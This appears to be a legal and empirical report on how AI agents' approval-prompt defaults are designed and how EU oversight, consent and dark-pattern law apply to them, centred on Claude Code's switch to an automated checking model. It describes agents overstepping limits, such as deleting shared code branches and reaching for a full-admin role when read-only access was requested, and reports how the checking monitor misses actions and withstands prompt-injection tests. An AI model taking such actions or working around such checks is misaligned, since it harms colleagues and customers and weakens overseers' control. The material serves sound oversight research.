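# Do Legal Duties of Human Oversight Govern the Default Settings of AI Agents' Approval Prompts?

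## Approval defaults and the three kinds of law that might govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions as well as producing text. It may run commands on a computer, send messages or buy goods. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with software tools that the model can call. Wrong actions can do damage that wrong text cannot, so developers often have a person review an action before the agent carries it out. The agent, or the software around it, displays an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse an action such as deleting a file or paying an invoice. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined in May and June 2026 used such prompts at least some of the time.

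An approval default is whatever the prompt's design makes happen, or makes easiest, unless the person chooses otherwise. The designer decides what happens if the person presses Enter without reading, walks away from the screen or clicks "always allow" once. Laws on human oversight, consent and manipulative design all have some bearing on these defaults, though legislators wrote most of them for other situations, such as cookie notices, online checkouts and software that scores job applicants. How far they apply depends first on which default is at issue.

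### Five design choices that share a name

The word "default" can mean different things even within a single product. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, "default" is the configuration value for the mode in which the agent asks before most actions. But according to Anthropic's documentation, sessions that a developer opens in a terminal now start in a different mode. People tend to confuse five separate design choices in this way.

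Preselection means that one answer in a single prompt is already selected, so pressing Enter or clicking the main button accepts it. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, "Allow Once" is the default action when a Copilot agent wants to run a terminal command, fetch a web page or open a file. A developer who wants to grant more has to open a menu. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a study of how AI agents (not people) respond to permission screens, distinguishes preselection from prominence, where a button stands out without being selected, and from friction, where a choice requires extra steps before it takes effect. Prominence and friction can also make one answer easier to choose than another, but only preselection lets a person approve without selecting anything.

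The mode in which a session starts determines whether approval prompts appear at all. New Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code start with manual permissions unless an organisation sets a different default. Users can switch to a mode in which a language model assesses each action and passes on only those it does not approve, or to one that runs everything without confirmation. Anthropic has made a similar automated check, which allows or blocks actions in place of a person, the default in Claude Code. The starting mode probably matters more than the design of the prompt's buttons, since a developer whose session begins with an automated check will seldom see them.

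The scope of an approval is how long it lasts and how much it covers. A standing approval, such as "allow for this session" or "always allow", also covers later actions. In an example from GitHub's instructions for its command-line agent, a developer who approves the "rm" command for the rest of the session so that the agent can delete one file also lets it run any other "rm" command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes permanent approval as the most common way for commercial products to reduce the number of prompts, and the worst for long-term security, because each click adds to what the agent may do without asking. Products also differ in how easily a person can withdraw an approval. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* documents a command that clears both the session's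 approvals and those saved for the current project. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way to permanently withdraw a folder permission except by using operating system features or uninstalling the program.

Some agents treat a user's silence as approval. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, waits thirty seconds for comments on its plan and goes ahead if none arrive, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*; the user can change that setting or click "Wait for my approval". Google's agent Jules has a similar timer, which approves the plan if the user navigates away, and Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience. Other software treats silence as refusal. In the Cursor coding tool, a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, and if the user is working in another window, the agent is told that the user rejected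 it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. Refusal was not obviously the safe outcome in that case, because the user had asked for a planning stage before any work began and the expired request removed it.

Bundling puts many actions behind one approval. It differs from scope in that the actions have already been proposed, at least in outline, when the person decides. A user may approve a whole plan instead of each step, or tick one box in Visual Studio Code to trust every tool that an outside server supplies. A bundle can also include a change of settings. In Claude Code, one of the answers that approves a plan also switches the session to the automated check. Some bundles are hard to recognise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, where approving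 that one line authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Automation bias, the default effect and habituation

Three psychological tendencies explain why these choices matter, and the legal arguments go wrong when they run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that researchers documented it in aviation, long before current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes its formal definition from earlier research and covers two types of error. In a commission error, a person follows a mistaken recommendation, as when a recruiter confirms the software's mistaken rejection of a candidate. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks a forged diploma.

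The default effect is people's tendency to keep the option already selected for them. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis that puts its average size at 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which is large for behavioural research. Researchers have offered three explanations for it: changing the option takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and people prefer to leave things as they are. The research covers decisions such as retirement saving, organ donation and insurance, and the estimate comes from published studies, which tend to favour positive results. The research therefore gives good reason to expect a default effect at an approval prompt, but the estimate is a poor guide to its size there.

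Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes it in both behaviour and brain activity when people repeatedly see the same computer warnings. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Developers who work with agents describe much the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all alike, and "stopped caring". About a quarter of the survey respondents said that their attention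 was limited or had declined, while 70% said they paid close attention. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge their own inattention.

Each of these tendencies can occur without the others. A person who trusts the agent too much will still approve a bad proposal when the prompt has two equal buttons and nothing preselected. A pre-ticked box on a paper form produces the default effect with no machine involved. The hundredth identical prompt gets little attention even if the prompt favours neither answer and the agent has a poor record. The remedies therefore differ. Preselecting "reject" instead of "approve" reverses the default effect but does not correct misplaced trust, and adding prompts to strengthen oversight makes habituation worse. More prompts may also push people towards broader approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts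 drive users to "always allow". Salerno and colleagues warn developers against reading repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may show only fatigue or a deadline.

Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act mentions. A lawyer who wants to use the Act against a preselected button must therefore show that the button encourages over-reliance on the system, or invoke the Act's general requirement of effective oversight. Proof that people tend to keep defaults would not be enough by itself.

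### A hiring agent, a shopping assistant and a coding agent

Three examples, two of them invented, make the legal questions easier to follow.

An employer uses a hiring agent that reads applications and proposes rejections in batches of fifty. The recruiter sees a list of names with "approve all" preselected, and one press of Enter sends the whole batch. The design combines preselection with bundling. Because the recruiter is reviewing a machine's recommendations, automation bias and the default effect both push toward approval. The risk falls on the applicants, who never see the screen.

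A consumer sets up a shopping assistant that can pay with a saved card. One of the set-up options, a box marked "always allow purchases", is already ticked. Anyone who clicks "continue" without unticking it gives standing approval for orders that nobody has yet proposed. This default combines preselection with a broad scope of approval. Automation bias plays little part, because at set-up there is no recommendation to trust. The person who clicks is usually the one who pays, though a child or a guest may later place the order.

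The coding agent, a real product with competitors, runs commands on a developer's machine. It asks for approval of some commands and leaves others to an automated check or a standing approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users refuse only 3% of individual requests, so the main worry is that they approve requests out of habit. A mistaken command may harm the developer, but it may as easily harm an employer, a colleague or a customer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote code store, of the kind that teams commonly share.

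### Oversight, consent and manipulation

Duties of human oversight require that a person be able to understand an AI system's output and, where necessary, overrule it. The leading example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, a category that carries the Act's strictest design duties and includes many recruitment systems. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority other than for personal purposes, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. These duties exist to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people the system affects, who in the hiring example are the applicants. Because the recruiter is there to help protect the applicants, it would hardly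 help the employer to show that the recruiter liked having "approve all" preselected.

Rules on valid consent determine whether a person really agreed to something, such as a payment, a contract or the use of personal data. They protect the person whose agreement the law requires. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, argues that a person is always the one consenting when an AI agent clicks "I agree", because the agent has no legal personality in European law. On that account, the agent's act generally binds the user only within the authority that the user gave. The ticked box in the shopping example therefore matters a good deal, because it is where the user supposedly authorised every later purchase. Consent rules fit less well where somebody else bears the consequences. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern what happens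 to bystanders who never dealt with the agent. For example, a developer may validly choose "always allow", but that choice is not consent from the colleague whose files the agent deletes.

Bans on unfair or manipulative practices apply to a business's conduct, whether or not any particular person agreed to anything. They cover dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits such designs on online platforms, EU consumer law prohibits practices likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. These rules generally protect the person using the interface, and consumer law protects that person only if they are a consumer. The shopper is a consumer, but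 a recruiter at work is not. The applicants are even further from protection because nobody manipulated any choice of theirs.

### What it means for a law to reach a default

A law governs an approval default most directly when its text mentions defaults. EU consumer law does this for extra charges. If a trader infers agreement to an additional payment from an option the consumer had to reject to avoid the charge, the trader must refund it. The Court of Justice of the EU came close to this in *Planet49* (2019), when it held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent to cookies. Under such provisions, the default's status is fairly clear, and the dispute is over what they cover, for instance whether an assistant's later orders count as additional payments.

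More often a law sets a general standard that an authority could apply to a default. Article 14 requires effective oversight. It mentions a "stop" button, but not preselected answers, timers or approval in batches. To find a preselected "approve all" unlawful, a regulator or court would have to decide that recruiters cannot oversee a system effectively through such a screen, and it would need some evidence of how recruiters behave. Until one rules on the question, the provider faces a legal risk whose size is hard to judge.

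A default can also matter only as evidence of another breach. If the shopping assistant charges a card without authority, the charge is the breach, and the ticked box helps explain why the buyer never agreed to it. EU data protection law restricts certain decisions that a machine makes alone. A preselected "approve all" and records of four-second reviews could help show that the recruiter's part in the rejections was a formality. The law does not forbid the default itself in either case. The employer could keep "approve all" preselected if it could prove in some other way that somebody had read the applications.

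## A coding agent whose default changed from asking to an automated check

Until March 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask its user before every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes that default as deliberately cautious, but notes that a developer could not give the agent a large task and walk away, because it would soon stop and wait for an answer. Some developers avoided the waiting by turning every prompt off. Over the next seven months, Anthropic made an automated check the default, first for some customers and then for most, and published the figures behind the decision. Those figures bear on the common assumption that everyone is safer when a person has to approve each action.

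### How the default changed

Anthropic released the check, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026 as a trial for customers on the Team plan. In this mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic advised them to do so in isolated environments, where a mistake could not affect anything of value. The company opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default on the paid Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day.

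According to Anthropic, existing customers who had never set a default mode saw a notice, and their new sessions began in auto mode. Those who had chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time offer to switch. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had fixed a mode for the organisation. The new default therefore applied to people who had never recorded a preference, some of whom may have liked the approval prompts and had no reason to say so.

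Business customers followed about six weeks later. In August auto mode was still optional on the Enterprise plan, for developers who connect through Anthropic's programming interface, and on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, from before the change, lists asking as the starting mode for all of them. Anthropic's release notes date the change to 25 September for interactive sessions on outside cloud platforms and 28 September for every plan and provider. So in December 2026 a company's developer who opens Claude Code in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code starts with the automated check, unless someone has changed the setting. Organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the American health privacy law, are an exception. Their sessions start in Manual, the mode that asks, although a developer can still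 switch modes.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of the other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organisations switched, but the announcement gave no date. In Cowork, the desktop agent, members can choose the automatic mode unless their organisation's administrators remove it from the menu. The evidence Anthropic published with the change concerns only Claude Code. Users of the other apps are not all programmers, and they may be approving a message or a document instead of a shell command.

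A developer can switch from auto mode back to Manual for a single session by pressing Shift+Tab once. If a plan is waiting for approval, however, Shift+Tab approves it, so Anthropic tells users to press Escape first if they only want to leave planning. To make every terminal session start by asking, a developer edits a settings file. An administrator can set a starting mode for the whole organisation or remove auto mode altogether. When Claude Code asks about a shell command in Manual mode, one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and ends most of the prompts for the rest of the session.

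### What the automated check reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the organisation has written, such as always requiring a person's approval for a certain command. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review, and sends nearly everything else to the second model to check. Anthropic publishes a long list of what the check blocks by default, including releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging code that no human has approved.

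When the check blocks something, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices in which a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the check caught the agent trying to use a role with full administrative control.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input so that a plausible excuse could not affect the result.

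Auto mode still shows some prompts. According to Anthropic, since 23 September, if nobody answers a prompt about a dangerous deletion within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on. In an earlier release, Anthropic renamed the asking mode from "default" to "Manual" and stopped Claude from moving on automatically when the user did not answer its questions. But auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the new default removes some requests for guidance as well as requests for permission.

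### What people did when the agent asked

Anthropic's case for the change starts with how rarely users refused permission prompts. In March it reported that users approved 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of caution. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a readable proposal at a natural stopping point than with another shell command in the middle of a task.

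Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing approval for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Separately, 62% of users had at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users often saw no prompt under the old default. Auto mode is stricter for some of them because it suspends the broadest standing approvals and sends the commands to the automated check.

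A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

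Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have stopped few additional commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The check missed 116 commands in total, so if testers had also reviewed the commands it allowed, they would have caught about one in twenty of its misses. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

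Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level. We would expect this decline from research on habituation to computer warnings. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session and don't track one person's attention over time.

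Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

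### Ten dangerous commands among a thousand prompts

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do serious damage. That proportion is invented, but the rates in the table come from Anthropic's tests. The last row uses the test Anthropic published in March, in which the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what its employees wanted.

| Default | Share of dangerous commands stopped | Stopped, of 10 | Carried out, of 10 |
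|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first, average tester | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Ask first, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Automated check, same planted commands | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Automated check, 52 real cases | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The check also blocks some actions that it should allow. In March it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. At that rate, it would block about 4 of the 990 harmless requests in this example. Usually the only consequence is a retry.

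A perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 990 of the 1,000 requests, or 99%, which is more than the 97% that Anthropic's users approve in practice. An approval log with hardly any refusals could therefore come from excellent review or from no review at all, and an auditor could tell which only by checking which requests were refused. At a 3% refusal rate, users would refuse 30 of the 1,000 requests. If they were no more alert than the average tester, one or two of those 30 would be dangerous, and the rest would be harmless commands that they did not want or understand.

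In this example, a developer who reliably spots nine in ten dangerous commands does slightly better than the check on the planted commands and clearly better on the real cases, so the change leaves that developer worse off. Anthropic conceded this when it launched the option, calling the check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

### Limits of a maker's test of its own product

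The testers were not working on their own code. A developer who knows that a folder holds three years of work has more reason to read a command that deletes it, and is more likely to recognise the danger. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6% rate probably still understates how careful people are with their own projects, but the true rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the automated check.

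Anthropic sells the product and gains when customers let it run for longer. In the same announcement, it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions. Testing "clearly dangerous" commands may also have made the check look more reliable than it is, because it targets well-known kinds of damage. The 52 real cases were less clear-cut. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the check would treat that as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

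Anthropic's systems had already flagged every session in the sample from real use, so 6.3% is not the rate of serious harm in ordinary work. Auto mode was also still optional in May and June. The people who chose it may have had different habits or safer tasks, which may explain some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4%.

Outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, with permission checks switched off, so the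 result is due much more to the models than to the check.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent research on people overseeing agents is much smaller in scale. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people tasks on 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Every participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They oversaw it by watching recordings of its work, and could object by pausing the video or skipping the task. Letting the video play counted as approval, so the study in effect tested a default that treats the agent's actions as approved unless the person objects.

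Oversight helped with many of the patterns. When a website preselected a setting that disadvantaged the user, a third of the people working alone avoided it, compared with 80% of those overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that participants did better under oversight in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a decline in two. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

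Much of the gain came from people's tendency to end the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Otherwise, they usually went along with the agent. They also reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page.

When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. This counts against treating Anthropic's experiment as proof that people cannot review an agent's actions. Participants met few such requests in a session of about an hour, whereas Anthropic says a developer may face dozens or hundreds in a day. Rare prompts at serious moments may work where constant ones fail, but Anthropic compared its automated check only with constant prompts.

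Agents can also leave in place a default that someone else set. In the first part of the same study, six agents encountered the preselected setting without a person watching. Four left it unchanged, including two that had noted the box was already ticked. The other two, Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

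These experiments do not measure how much the starting mode itself affects which mode people use. As a rough guide, if half of people would choose an option unprompted, making it the default would raise that share to about three-quarters, assuming the average effect (0.68 standard deviations) in the meta-analysis that *Framing the Default* cites. Irritation can overcome such an effect. In the Claude Code figures, a quarter of sessions began with the checks off at a time when users had to turn them off themselves. Auto mode interrupts people far less, so they have less reason to leave it, and more of them will probably keep the new default than kept the old one.

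### Where other agents start

Not all other makers have made this change. Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code still ask the user for approval by default, and the optional automated check refers doubtful cases to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, when an action is blocked, the agent normally tries another approach before turning to the user.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers its own automated check, called Auto-review, and a Full Access mode. In the Trajectory Labs test, prompt injection succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. The test also used browser tools supplied by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in either company's browser extension. Even so, the Codex figures suggest that a check can prevent most of the attacks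 that would otherwise succeed and still let a fair number through, so it matters which check a maker uses by default.

Anthropic uses a different default when nobody is at the screen. If a developer runs Claude Code from a script without setting a mode, current versions start in Manual and, according to Anthropic, deny any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. For a few weeks in the autumn, some scripted runs started in auto mode instead.

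### The factual question for the law

On the evidence so far, an agent that asks first may prevent less harm than one that lets software decide, even though asking looks more protective. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the legal duty. Suppose a regulator ordered Anthropic to restore the old default to protect colleagues and customers whose files a coding agent might delete. On the testers' figures, more of that damage would then occur, unless the company also found a way to make people read the prompts. Whether an automated check could ever count as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a separate legal question.

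The check's record of stopping planted dangerous commands is weak support for using a similar default where the law requires a person's own agreement. If a shopping assistant orders the wrong shoes, a safety check would not flag the order as destructive, but the buyer still did not agree to pay for them. The check's mistakes in the 52 real cases also tended to be about consent, because it treated a loosely related instruction as permission.

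Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. But except in organisations with the HIPAA configuration, the built-in default is the same for all work, so a developer about to make such a change has to remember the advice and switch to Manual, or write a rule in advance that forces a prompt.

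## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, applied to a hiring agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for. Article 14 therefore normally applies to a hiring agent but not to a coding agent, even when both run on the same language model and ask for approval through much the same prompt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The technology is identical, but the first must meet the full set of high-risk duties and the second only transparency rules.

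The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* likewise treats agents as covered by the Act's existing definition of an AI system, not as a separate category. The stricter duties apply only to agents that count as high-risk, and for uses such as recruitment they start on 2 December 2027. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Which agents count as high-risk

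Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment* describes a tool, close to the invented hiring agent, that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the candidates. Recruiters can review or override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a main input to their decision. An agent that proposes rejections fifty at a time influences the outcome at least as much.

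Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database. The exception never covers a system that profiles applicants.

Having a recruiter approve each rejection does not take a hiring agent out of the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". The law firm Freshfields sees one possible exception in the draft, because the extent of human involvement may help to show that a system does only preparatory work. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the draft extends its approach to linked agents whose combined actions serve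 a high-risk purpose, so dividing the job among several agents does not avoid the classification either.

Annex III does not list software development or shopping, so an agent sold for either purpose normally falls outside Article 14. The status of a general office agent is less certain. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026.

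An employer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates its own agent to sift CVs. Such an employer would have a deployer's duties as well as a provider's design duties, and would be responsible for the approval default it chose.

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Amendments to the Act earlier that month did not change this article.

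Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An approval prompt is such a tool, since the recruiter uses it to see the proposed rejections and decide on them. The duty therefore covers the layout of the screen, although the paragraph doesn't describe a good layout.

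Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. In hiring, the obvious risk is discrimination. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The recruiter is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider cannot rely on the recruiter to make up for a badly built ranking.

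Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. An agent that sends rejection emails on its own needs closer oversight than one that only gives the recruiter a list of candidates. The provider may build the measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On its face, this choice would let a provider ship the product with "approve all" preselected and advise employers to switch it off.

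Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter, this could mean |
|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | knowing that the agent reads foreign diplomas badly, and noticing when its rejection rate jumps |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | knowing that people accept such proposals too readily |
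| (c) interpret the output correctly | seeing why the agent proposed each rejection |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | keeping an applicant whom the agent wanted to reject |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | halting the agent before it sends the rest of the batch |

A preselected "approve all" leaves ability (d) formally intact, because the recruiter can still remove a name from the batch. It weakens (b) more, which applies particularly to systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, because the recruiter can press Enter without reading the names or considering whether to trust the agent.

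Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the "stop" button requirement in ability (e) is written as if halting were simple, although an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no safe state to return to. The hiring agent is an easier case at first, because an employer can withdraw a rejection while the job is open. The employer usually can't do so after someone else has signed the contract.

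Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have each verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A timer that approved a match if nobody responded within thirty seconds would plainly breach the rule. Article 14 does not settle what happens when nobody responds to other kinds of system, including hiring agents.

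### Risk management, instructions and the recruiter's working day

Other articles of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) fill in part of what Article 14 leaves open. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks of a high-risk system, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must first eliminate or reduce these risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then control the risks that it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

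The provider has to deal with the risk that recruiters will press Enter without reading an application, whether or not its instructions tell them to read every one. If they do, the provider might call pressing Enter without reading misuse, but such misuse is very easy to foresee when the provider has preselected the button, and Article 9 requires providers to assess foreseeable misuse. If the instructions do not ask recruiters to read the applications, pressing Enter without reading them is the intended use.

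Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the oversight measures and any foreseeable circumstances in which the system may put fundamental rights at risk. A provider whose own trials showed recruiters approving whole batches without reading them would have to tell employers. This would help a careful employer, but it would not change the approval button itself.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the employer to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that switches on "approve all" against the instructions is in breach, even if the provider has met all of its own duties.

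Laux and Ruschemeier find that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer largely controls workload, training and the consequences of a bad decision for the person who made it. They conclude that Article 26(2), read with Article 14, plausibly obliges deployers to enable awareness too, as far as they control the causes of the bias. The wording supports this only indirectly, since Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias and Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

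Arithmetic supports them on the substance. A recruiter with 400 proposed rejections and one hour to review them has nine seconds for each. At one minute each, the job would take six hours and forty minutes. Nine seconds is too short to read a CV, however the buttons are arranged, so if the employer allows only an hour, most of the fault lies with the employer. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened a separate, general duty to train staff about AI. Employers previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support it. Article 26(2)'s specific requirement that overseers be competent and trained therefore matters more than it did.

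### The narrow reading

A provider's lawyer would first point out that paragraph 4 requires that the overseer be "enabled" to do certain things, not that they actually do them. The recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, and the article never mentions default settings.

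On this reading, the provider complies if it puts a notice above the batch ("People tend to rely too much on automated recommendations") and lets the recruiter open any application and reverse any rejection. The employer is responsible for what the recruiter then does. The rule on biometric identification supports this reading, since the legislators wrote a strict confirmation requirement there but none for hiring.

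The drafting history offers a little more support. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament cited experiments on over-reliance and called for "safety by design" and meaningful human oversight to overcome it. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purposes, contain no such passage. A lawyer could cite this omission to argue that the legislators settled for something weaker, though recitals get shorter for many reasons, and the binding text had referred to automation bias since the Commission's first draft in April 2021.

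The narrow reading has trouble with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If the provider's notice were always on the screen and recruiters still approved every batch unread for a year, they would have been enabled to do all five things in paragraph 4. It would still be odd to say that people had effectively overseen the system, or could be expected to. Paragraph 4 also states that its list serves to implement paragraphs 1, 2 and 3. The list is a means to effective oversight, so it makes little sense to treat completing it as proof that the oversight is effective.

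Article 9 creates a second problem. If a provider must try to reduce a risk through design before relying on information, it cannot normally address the risk from a preselected button by printing a warning next to it. The provider would have to show that removing the preselection was not technically feasible, which would be hard to argue when the change takes a single line of code.

### The broad reading

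Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat the awareness duty as a simple notification requirement, but they reject that interpretation. In their view, Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so it requires measures that make automation bias less likely. The requirement would be meaningless if providers never checked whether their measures work.

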